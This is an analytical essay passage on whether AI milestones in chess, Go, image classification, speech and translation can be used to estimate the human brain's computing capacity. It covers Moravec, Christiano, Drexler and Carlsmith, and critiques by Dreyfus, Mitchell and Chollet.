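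We should not treat these networks as equal to Kasparov, however. The one that scored 2895 against people scored only 2299 against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling any searchless network a grandmaster, since nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Apart from blitz on Lichess, they know of only one set of games against a person, a five-game exhibition with a player rated 2100. They also found that skill at chess puzzles is a poor guide to playing strength. When they trained a network on puzzles alone, it solved them better than any other version they tried, but its playing strength fell by about 260 Elo points.

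Searching still makes programs stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it followed its network's first suggestion and 2470 when it explored 400 continuations per move. Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that they combined the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with a new 191-million-parameter network, and that the program then outperformed fields that included Stockfish.

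These networks are less suited to old hardware than Stockfish is. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish could do the same with half the compute. An old machine might not be able to run a large network at all. One reader disagreed, arguing that a computer could load the network one layer at a time, though this would be slower.

Training is a different matter. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the cost of generating AlphaZero's training games in the millions of dollars. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on just eight graphics processors, but it learned from 500 million games that an earlier network of about 100 million parameters had already played. That earlier network examined about 600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, this comes to

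500 million × 200 × 600 = 6 × 10^13 evaluations

Each evaluation takes around 6 billion FLOP, assuming one FLOP per parameter for each of the 64 squares, so the games took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This figure is rough because the search can sometimes reuse earlier evaluations. At one FLOP per instruction, a machine with the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for the brain would need about 120 years to play those games, and the 486 would need about 170 million years.

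### Christiano's comparison with an insect

Moravec used chess to argue that matching the brain would take a lot of hardware. Paul Christiano, who was then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, drew a nearly opposite lesson in a 2018 interview. He said that "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess much better than a human, though people once thought that chess and Go made full use of human intelligence. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better. He found it conceivable that something only as smart as a crow would outcompete people at science and engineering if it were designed for that work.

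Moravec equated 100 MIPS with the 100,000 neurons of a housefly. If Hippke is right that 68 MIPS is enough to play chess at Kasparov's level, a computer can do it with less computing power than Moravec attributed to a housefly's brain.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes checked Christiano's claim for neural networks in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and found it plausible. He guessed that AlphaZero's chess network had fewer than 50 million parameters, compared with perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses in a honey bee. Ruoss and colleagues give the size of AlphaZero's networks as 27.6 million parameters, which is within his guess and means the bee has about 36 synapses for every parameter.

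But a parameter can do more work than a synapse. AlphaZero's network applies the same parameters at each of the 64 squares, and

27.6 million × 64 = 1.77 billion

which is also the number of FLOP that Monroe and Chalmers give for one evaluation. A synapse connects two particular cells and cannot do its work in 64 places at once. Nerve tissue with the same layout would need a separate connection for each use, or about 1.8 billion, nearly twice as many as the bee has. The chess network stores much less than an insect's brain could, but it isn't much smaller if we count the connections that a brain would need to do the same work.

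Counting operations gives a similar answer. If AlphaZero examines 400 positions in three minutes, it uses about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's ranges for the human brain are 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. If we apply them to the bee, its billion synapses use 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s, and AlphaZero is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Stockfish, at 68 million instructions per second, falls below it. So Christiano's comparison works well for Stockfish, whose strength comes from decades of work by programmers. But a network like AlphaZero's needs about as much computation as an insect's brain, or somewhat more if it examines more positions.

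Either way, chess at Kasparov's level needs only a tiny fraction of the human brain's computing power, on any of the estimates. The brain may be bad at chess, in which case f is around a millionth for chess and we learn nothing about the hardware needed for tasks the brain is good at. Or well-designed programs may be able to do most intellectual work with far less computation than the brain uses, and chess was one of the first tasks for which people found such a program. Christiano takes the second possibility seriously in his remark about crows. Results from chess fit both explanations, because both imply the same low f for chess and differ only about f for other tasks.

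### The cost of playing Go

Go was long harder for computers than chess, because a player has many more moves to choose from and it is hard to write a rule that judges who is ahead. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind reported the following year that this version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, spread over many machines. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on four TPUs in one machine and beat the earlier version by 100 games to none.

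Anyone who had used the match with Lee to estimate the brain's capacity would have had to divide the estimate by at least twelve a year and a half later, whatever task fraction they had chosen. AlphaGo Zero was also far stronger than beating Lee required, so matching him would have taken even less hardware.

As in chess, training took far more computation than playing. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days before it beat its predecessor, and it simulated 1,600 continuations for each move. At around 200 moves a game, it played about a billion moves. The computation needed for training then fell as well. In 2019, David Wu reported that his open-source program KataGo had overtaken a strong open copy of AlphaZero's method after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. The earlier program had used thousands of them for two weeks.

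By 2021 a trained network could play respectable Go on almost any computer. A reader of Christiano's post on chess programs reported that KataGo, running on a single processor core and considering only one position per move, ranked 5 dan on an online Go server, the level of a strong amateur. The reader wrote that Go programs from before neural networks could not reach this level even on large computing clusters. Because the search methods were comparatively old, he thought the improvement came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical.

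If he was right, Go differs from chess because even a Go network that needs little hardware to run must first be trained, and older machines could not have done that training in any reasonable time. Programmers developed chess programs that needed little hardware through steady work, which they could conceivably have done earlier on slower machines. Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that progress in neural networks follows entirely different rules from progress in other software, so we might still learn something about both from chess.

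### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Estimates based on Go also assume that a program that beats the best humans has mastered the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that this was not true of KataGo. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and these adversaries won more than 97% of their games against it at settings that made it superhuman. The adversaries won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing well. Most famously, they used a "cyclic attack", in which the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger.

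*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the adversaries lose easily to amateur players. An amateur can beat a program that beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, so no single rating can rank all four by strength. The same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it to beat those programs consistently.

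Wang and colleagues found that the basic weakness remained even after KataGo had trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training KataGo on hand-constructed positions illustrating the attack, alternating between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

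Deep Blue had a similar problem in its first match with Kasparov, in 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov soon found its weaknesses and lost none of the remaining five. IBM's team had more than a year to improve the machine before the rematch. A person who keeps losing to the same trick usually works out what is wrong much sooner, and doesn't need someone else to retrain them.

This limits what we can learn about hardware from a milestone in Go. KataGo's computer is powerful enough to run a program that beats professionals who play normally, but nobody has shown that it could run one that plays soundly against any opponent, including one that looks for its blind spots. A better training method might supply the missing ability without extra running compute. But if the program has to detect an unfamiliar threat and adapt during the game, that learning would add to the running compute,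 and we can't estimate how much from the match with Lee Sedol.

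## Matching perception and language tasks to fractions of the brain

Recognising objects and understanding speech are better tests of the brain's capacity than chess or Go, because the brain does them quickly and well. By 2017 neural networks could do parts of both about as well as people. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler used such networks to estimate how much computing the brain does. He concluded that a computer priced at $150,000 in 2017 probably equalled or exceeded the human brain in raw capacity.

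### The ratio method

The computer was a machine for deep learning from Nvidia, rated at 960 trillion FLOP/s, which Drexler rounded to 1 PFLOP/s. He took a narrow system of roughly human quality and worked out how many FLOP/s it needs to do its task at human speed. Dividing that by 1 PFLOP/s gives the fraction of the machine that the task occupies. He then estimated the task fraction, the equivalent figure for the brain, and divided it by the machine's:

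R = task fraction ÷ machine fraction

R is the number of brains that a 1 PFLOP/s machine matches in computing capacity. If a task uses a thousandth of the brain but only a hundred-thousandth of the machine, R is 100.

The size of the machine drops out if we ask about the brain's capacity instead:

implied brain capacity = FLOP/s needed for the task ÷ task fraction

Drexler also calculated H/f, as in the Deep Blue estimate, but he based his fractions on how much of the cortex deals with vision, hearing and language.

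The method treats both the brain and the program as black boxes, so it does not require estimating how many FLOP a nerve impulse is worth. Drexler also thought that comparing machines only with similar machines would roughly account for limits such as memory bandwidth. That holds only if a general system would strain memory about as much as the narrow ones do. The method also assumes the machine runs at its rated speed. If it achieved only 15 to 35% of its peak, as Denain and Wu assume for training, every R would fall by a factor of three to seven.

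The first of his four cases was image classification. Networks based on Google's Inception design could sort pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, and they needed about 10 GFLOP/s (1 GFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s) to process ten pictures a second. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and he supposed that equivalent work would take 1% of it.

For speech, he used Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system that transcribed English and Mandarin with near-human or better accuracy. It needed about 1 GFLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. He estimated that the relevant parts of the cortex make up more than 1% of the brain and assumed that transcription would use a tenth of them.

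Google's translation system, which had reportedly approached human quality, needed about 100 GFLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler thought a person might use as much as 1% of the brain's activity for the part of translation the system performed, which covers vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not a broader understanding of the text.

The fourth case was Moravec's comparison of the retina with robot vision.

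| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Task fraction | R | Implied brain capacity (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 10^10 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Speech transcription | 10^9 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translation | 10^11 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^-5 | 10 | 10^14 |

The last row counts one FLOP per instruction. Drexler thought that average brain tissue is less active than a working retina, and that allowing for this would raise R above 100 and bring the implied capacity below 10^13 FLOP/s.

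### Changing the task fraction

No part of the brain does exactly what any of these programs does. Drexler acknowledged that any comparison is approximate at best, but he argued that the uncertainty has limits. The visual cortex occupies about 20% of the brain and devotes substantial resources to extracting features from images, as these networks do. He thought it would be hard to argue that the fraction of the brain used for this early part of vision was greater than 0.1 or less than 0.001.

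He gave that range only for vision, but we can apply it to the other two tasks to see how much depends on it:

| Task fraction | Brain capacity from images | From speech | From translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^11 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 0.01 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^13 |
| 0.001 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 10^14 |

Across this range, R for images runs from 100 to 10,000. Drexler uses 100, the lowest value and so the least favourable to his conclusion. Even with a fraction of 0.001 for translation, the machine would have the computing capacity of ten brains.

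If the brain's capacity were 1 PFLOP/s, the task fraction would have to be 1/100,000 for images, 1/10,000 for translation and 1/1,000,000 for speech. If activity were spread evenly over the brain's 100 billion neurons, transcribing speech would take 100,000 of them, about the number Moravec gave for a housefly. Drexler argued that anyone who thinks 1 PFLOP/s falls short of a brain has to accept implausibly small fractions like these for a wide range of perceptual and cognitive tasks.

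This argument deals well with modest errors in the fractions, but less well with a mistake that affects every case in the same way. If all three networks do much less than the tissue he matched them with, all three fractions are too high, and the agreement between the cases is weak evidence. He chose the fractions by judgement, knowing the amounts of computation he would divide by them, and rounded everything heavily.

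### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method and tried it with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little computation. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and its top five guesses include the right label 95% of the time, roughly human accuracy. At ten pictures a second, that is 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as Drexler's figure for Inception. But Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler's.

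Most of the difference comes from an allowance for quality. Carlsmith did not accept that the network was as good as a person, so he multiplied its computation by a guess at how much more full human performance would take. A factor of 10 would roughly cover the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and a typical classifier takes in 150,000 numbers. A factor of 100 reflects the computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that handled everyday photographs better. He raised this to 1,000 to allow for further improvements and admitted that the number was more or less made up.

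His task fractions are also smaller. He went by neuron count and put the visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain, with 0.3 to 3% in V1, the area that does the first stage of cortical processing. The visual cortex would have a larger share by volume, because the cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of brain | Allowance for quality | Implied brain capacity (FLOP/s) |
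|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, multiplying 10^10 FLOP/s by 100 gives 10^12, and dividing that by 0.1% gives 10^15 FLOP/s. On that row, 1 PFLOP/s is equivalent to between a tenth of a brain and one brain.

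Carlsmith put very little weight on these numbers and used them mainly to check the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that he had reached by counting activity in the brain. An estimate well above the top of that range requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to reproduce 1% of V1. He took this as weak evidence that his range was not much too low.

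His largest doubt was whether the task fraction means anything. He asked what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. No fraction is right, not even a millionth, because a wheelbarrow does not do a small part of what legs do. A classifier and the visual cortex may be related in the same way.

Neuroscientists have found much activity in V1 that is unrelated to naming objects. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to pictures also reflect the animal's movements, and their response to the same picture changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in missing stages of an interrupted motion. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do.

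Even at naming objects, the classifiers were not clearly as good as people. Tiny changes to an image could fool them. Some lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual clues from background and viewpoint, although newer networks recovered much of that accuracy. The classifiers chose among 1,000 categories, while a person can probably tell apart more than 10,000, including particular mugs and chairs. But networks did slightly better than people on unaltered pictures shown for only a fifth of a second.

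### Comparisons with recordings from the brain

One way to put the task fraction on a firmer footing is to ask how much of the activity in a brain area a network can predict. Carlsmith made a loose attempt using a 2019 study of monkeys by Cadena and colleagues. In about half of the V1 neurons they recorded, the picture on display accounted for a reasonable share of the variation in firing, on average 28%. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of that share. Multiplying these together gives

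0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07

so the network accounts for about 7% of the activity in V1. If V1 has 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons, that is 0.02 to 0.2% of the whole brain. Dividing EfficientNet-B2's 10^10 FLOP/s by this fraction gives 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, before any allowance for quality. This is close to Drexler's result, and it depends less on judgement.

But a model can predict activity without doing the work that causes it. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, pointed out that one could describe half the variation in a computer's transistors from a single trivial fact about the computer. Later work has made this objection more serious. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared networks with brain scans of people viewing scenes, and attributed much of the match to a small set of coarse features.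 *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reported that the standard tests barely distinguish between networks with similar scores, and suggested that a middling score may reflect general-purpose features of images rather than a shared way of solving the task. If so, the 7% partly measures what pictures have in common, and the true task fraction could be much smaller.

Better classifiers have not become better models of the brain either. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examines how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition in monkeys. The best predictions improved with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70% and the networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Beyond that, more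 accurate networks made worse predictions. EVA-02, which beat people at ImageNet in 2023, did no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019 designed for phones.

A network can match human performance without working as the brain does. This is not in itself an objection to the functional method, but the reason for the difference matters. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and found that the most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as background textures. A network that recognises a boat by the water around it is doing an easier task than the visual cortex does, so the computation it uses is too low an estimate of what the harder task requires.

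How much more would the harder job take? Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, provide some data on this. They trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and scored them on how well they matched recordings from monkeys' visual areas and the mistakes that primates make in naming objects. With C as the training compute in units of 10^13 FLOP, the scores followed

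match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

where 1 is a perfect match. More training compute will never bring the first score above 0.48. The second keeps rising, but extremely slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000 times the training compute. Gokce and Schrimpf found it best to spend most of any increase on more data, with the size of the network growing as C^0.3. A hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute would then go with a network about 30 times larger, which would cost roughly 30 times as much to run.

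By this calculation, Carlsmith's allowance of 1,000 would halve the gap twice. That makes his high estimate look less excessive than he feared, at least for networks trained in the usual way on labelled pictures. But a network scores higher for making the same mistakes as a primate, which general intelligence does not require. The slow progress may also be due to how the networks are trained rather than their size. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the features that people had marked, the networks responded to tiny changes in an image more as people do, and predicted the activity of neurons better. They changed the training, which does not affect how much computation a network of a given size needs to run.

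Recent work also bears on how much of the visual cortex to count. The cortex processes visual signals along several routes, of which the ventral stream is the most involved in recognising objects. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared brain activity in three streams with AlexNet, an early image classifier. On the usual measure, AlexNet predicted all three about equally well. On a stricter measure, which compares the separate components of the activity, it scored 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.058 for the dorsal and 0.047 for the lateral stream, not much better than an untrained network. Drexler's upper limit of 0.1 for the task fraction would credit the classifier with half of the visual cortex, which is hard to defend if the classifier resembles only one stream. His working figure of 0.001 assumes so little of the visual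 cortex that this result does not undermine it.

For speech and language, researchers have found that the middle layers of a network match brain activity best. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) compared Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with recordings from electrodes on the surface of people's brains, and found that its intermediate layers matched speech cortex best. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that the best-matching layer in six language models was 40 to 70% of the way through the network. If only the layers up to that point correspond to the brain tissue being compared, we should count only about half of the network's computation, which would roughly halve the implied brain capacity.

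A factor of two hardly matters here because the six language models differ far more in how much computation they use. The smallest has 125 million parameters and the largest 13 billion, and computation per word grows roughly in line with size. Every model has a layer that predicts the brain best, so we can't use the existence of such a layer to choose which model's computation to divide by the task fraction.

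### Whether the solved tasks are typical

Drexler chose tasks that machines had already mastered, and these may need relatively little computation. Object detection, in which a network has to locate every object in a picture as well as name it, can take far more. Carlsmith notes that EfficientDet-D7, one of the best detectors of 2020, used 3 × 10^11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as the image classifier EfficientNet-B2. At ten pictures a second, that is 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If we keep Drexler's task fraction of 0.001, the implied capacity of the brain rises to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and R, the number of brains that 1 PFLOP/s could match, falls from 100 to a third. Locating objects presumably takes more of the brain than naming one, and a fraction of 0.01 would raise R to about 3, but that is still far below the 100 implied by image classification, a closely related task.

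Estimates based on hearing show a similar spread. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity from a program by Lloyd Watts that located the sources of sounds. According to Carlsmith's summary, the program needed 10^11 calculations a second for a task that took up 0.1% of the brain, which implies a capacity of 10^14 for the whole brain. Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech with a hundredth of the computation, and Drexler gave it the same task fraction, which implies a capacity of 10^12.

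There is also reason to expect Drexler's list to omit tasks that require much more computation. His most demanding example needed only a ten-thousandth of what his machine could run, but developers also had to train these networks. Drexler estimated that training the image and speech systems took about 10^19 FLOP, or three hours on his machine. With the same amount of data, a network that needed a thousand times as much computation per picture would have taken about four months to train. Researchers who needed to try dozens of designs could hardly have worked that way in 2015, so tasks that require such networks would have remained unsolved and unavailable for his comparison.

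Drexler's three modern cases together cover only 1.2% of the brain's activity, by his own fractions, and need 111 GFLOP/s. An estimate for the whole brain requires an assumption about the other 98.8%. If it needs the same computation per unit of activity, the total is about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If it needs a hundred times as much, the total is about 9 × 10^14, and 1 PFLOP/s is still roughly one brain. His conclusion fails only if the rest needs well over a hundred times as much. This is a wide margin, but going from naming objects to detecting them increased the computation needed by at least that much.

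The premise also fails for chess. Combining the computing power a modern chess program needs with Moravec's figure of 1/30 gives an estimate of the brain's computing power about 500 times lower than Drexler's lowest. If this is because brains are bad at chess, the premise applies only to tasks the brain does efficiently, and nobody knows how efficiently it plans a project or works out a proof.

Drexler counted only brain activity that could contribute to a task at the moment. He deliberately left out the formation of long-term memories, because people learn continually while the networks he considered learned first and then stayed fixed. The comparison, which he said dealt only with speed and throughput, also excluded the networks' limited ability to generalise and their need for enormous amounts of data. He concluded that hardware with substantially superhuman capacity will accompany the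 eventual arrival of software with broad abilities. This prediction of a hardware overhang depends on broad software using computation about as efficiently as the narrow programs he started from.

### Building general ability from narrow systems

Drexler expected this because, he argued, broad ability generally comes from coordinating narrower abilities. A company can do what none of its employees could do alone because it divides the work among people who know different things. An organic chemist and a financial manager need to exchange little information, and merging their jobs would bring little benefit. He expected AI to develop similarly, as a large and growing collection of specialised services. In his view, a collection that could also develop new services for unfamiliar tasks would be a general intelligence, even if it was not a single agent.

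*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that artificial general intelligence may first emerge as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. None of these agents would be generally intelligent, and the generality would come from their working together.

If this is right, coordination also takes some computation, because something has to pick the right service for each task. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. Finding the nearest services then takes little computation. He cites an algorithm that finds the 100 closest entries among more than 10 million in milliseconds on a single ordinary processor.

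Networks can also divide the work internally. In a "mixture of experts", one component passes each piece of the input to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. Google researchers used this to increase a translation system's capacity up to 1,000 times with little extra computation per sentence. The unused experts take up memory but do no arithmetic. A collection of services should behave the same way, so a broad system could need far more memory than a narrow one while using only somewhat more FLOP/s.

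The argument works best for tasks that have little to do with each other. Vision is tied to other tasks, as Drexler observed when he discussed the task fraction. Even early visual processing in the brain mixes with signals from higher areas about context and attention, which is part of why it is hard to say how much of the activity belongs to feature extraction. If a general system needs the same mixing, its components will have to exchange information constantly and may have to run several times before they converge on an interpretation. Ten exchanges per picture would require ten times as much computation for classification. The narrow systems in his comparison processed each picture only once, so the computation measured for them excludes these exchanges.

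Unfamiliar tasks require even more computation. When no existing service fits, Drexler's system would train a new one, and he acknowledged that the first use would then require data and training. He estimated that training the translation system took about 10^21 FLOP. A 1 PFLOP/s machine would need 12 days for that, which is fast by human standards. The translation case implies only 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, and a machine of that speed would need about three years, during which it could do nothing else.

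## Arguments about inferring general ability from skill at one task

Moravec and Drexler assumed that the rest of intelligence takes about as much computation, per unit of brain activity, as the tasks machines had already mastered. Since the 1960s, critics have questioned a more basic assumption, that success at one task is evidence of progress towards general intelligence at all. Most of their arguments concern programs rather than hardware, but if they are right, the hardware used to reach a milestone is weak evidence of what general intelligence requires.

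### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the first decade of AI for the RAND Corporation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He found dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving and translation. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon. He asked whether AI was moving along a continuum, on which each step is harder than the last, or, like the tree climber, facing a discontinuity.

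Dreyfus's clearest case was translation. In 1954 a researcher built a mechanical dictionary that converted a text one item at a time, and many people expected high-quality automatic translation to follow soon. Ten years later, after five US government agencies had spent about $16 million, it was still far off. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many of the simplest problems, but the few that remained were very hard. He called this kind of optimism the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) writes that such thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in".

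The fallacy bears directly on the proportionality premise, which Moravec and Drexler used to scale up from one task to the whole brain. The energy a climber uses per metre is a poor guide to the fuel a moon rocket needs. Similarly, a mechanical dictionary needs only a handful of operations per word, while the Google network that Drexler used needed about 10^11 FLOP to translate a sentence. An estimate of the computation needed for translation based on the dictionary would have been too low by many orders of magnitude.

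Machines did eventually succeed at translation, though, and at chess. Dreyfus had argued that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then starts "counting out" possible moves. Programs could only count, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each move ahead. He noted that a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, three years after Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within a decade. Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but it won mainly by counting. For chess, faster machines and better programs were able to close a gap that had looked like a difference in kind.

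Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus was right that early success does not guarantee later success, but his claims about where the obstacles lay were weaker.

### Names that suggest more than the machine can do

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) found the same fallacy in more recent claims. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called the language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Each claim assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum.

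She thought that the names people give to programs and tests encourage this assumption. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for the habit of labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understands. Researchers do something similar when they name benchmarks. When machines outscored people on sets of questions about short texts, headlines announced that computers were becoming better than humans at reading. But the questions tested only a limited version of reading, and many such tests let a machine learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that produce correct answers without the ability being tested.

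People can make the same mistake when they estimate what fraction of the brain a task uses. Drexler matched image classification with the visual cortex, but the word "vision" makes the two seem more alike than they are.

Mitchell also argued that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be far harder for an AI system. Mitchell's list of technologies that had proved much harder than expected included conversational companions, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. A list of things machines cannot do is therefore unreliable evidence for a discontinuity, as Bar-Hillel's also was. By 2021 Mitchell could count translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.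 None of this refutes her point about what we may infer from a machine's success.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more precise objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separated skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. A developer can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data.

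To show that data alone can be enough, he described a program that stores past situations with a good response to each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its response. With a dense enough sample of situations from any one video game, it could play that game well. It would still be unable to play a different game, no matter how many more examples of the first it stored.

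He thought the neural networks of 2019 were fairly similar. OpenAI had trained OpenAI Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

We think a person who plays chess well is intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. But skill at chess does not by itself imply those abilities. In 1973 Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the processes involved in the game, and builders of chess programs assumed they would have to reproduce them. Human players do use these processes, but a program can take shortcuts that bypass almost all of them. Chollet concluded that "there is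 no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself the learning of new skills across a broad range of tasks.

On this view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, and a program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. Every estimate based on the computation needed to run a program therefore omits the work of figuring out how to do the task. Deep Blue used 3 million MIPS to run the finished program, but that figure excludes the thinking that IBM's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them did to work out how it should play. A general system would have to do such work itself when it met an unfamiliar task, and the match with Kasparov does not show how much computation that takes. The objection is weaker if general intelligence means performing a fixed list of tasks, because developers could then build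 each skill separately.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet's test, ARC, consists of visual puzzles whose rule the solver must work out from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that ARC tests learning within a single episode, so it does not show whether a system retains a skill or gets better at related tasks. Bennett objects on more theoretical grounds that what a program achieves depends on the machine that runs it and the surroundings it acts in, so a measure of the software alone is partly arbitrary.

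Even a perfect test of learning would not show how much computation general intelligence requires. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

Supporters of AI have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics said that this was not thinking. Moravec saw the same pattern with arithmetic. People were impressed by the first computers and called them "giant brains", because calculation had required human intelligence and years of training, but they later stopped being impressed.

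He gave two explanations. Computers' obvious stupidity at other things affects our judgement, and people do long calculations in such small, visible steps that there seems to be nothing more to them. The thinking behind good chess is hidden even from the player, which is why Kasparov could sense an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue while its builders saw only a large database and raw speed.

Chollet answered that the complaint confuses a process with its product. Critics can consistently deny that a chess program is intelligent while crediting the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Critics also did not always wait for the machine to win. In February 1996, just after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported that many cognitive scientists and philosophers were already asking what intelligence is.

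In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) defended the machine, although he agreed with much of the criticism of it. He admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Many commentators dismissed Deep Blue's victory because the machine searched "blindly" through millions of positions without understanding them. McDermott thought this was a bad argument, because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and the operations of a single neuron look just as blind.

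To McDermott, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess made no more sense than denying that aeroplanes fly because their wings stay still. Grandmasters are not aware of searching millions of positions, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The right position "just occurs" to the player, and we call this insight. If a computer did the same, we would watch it check the positions one by one and call it mechanical.

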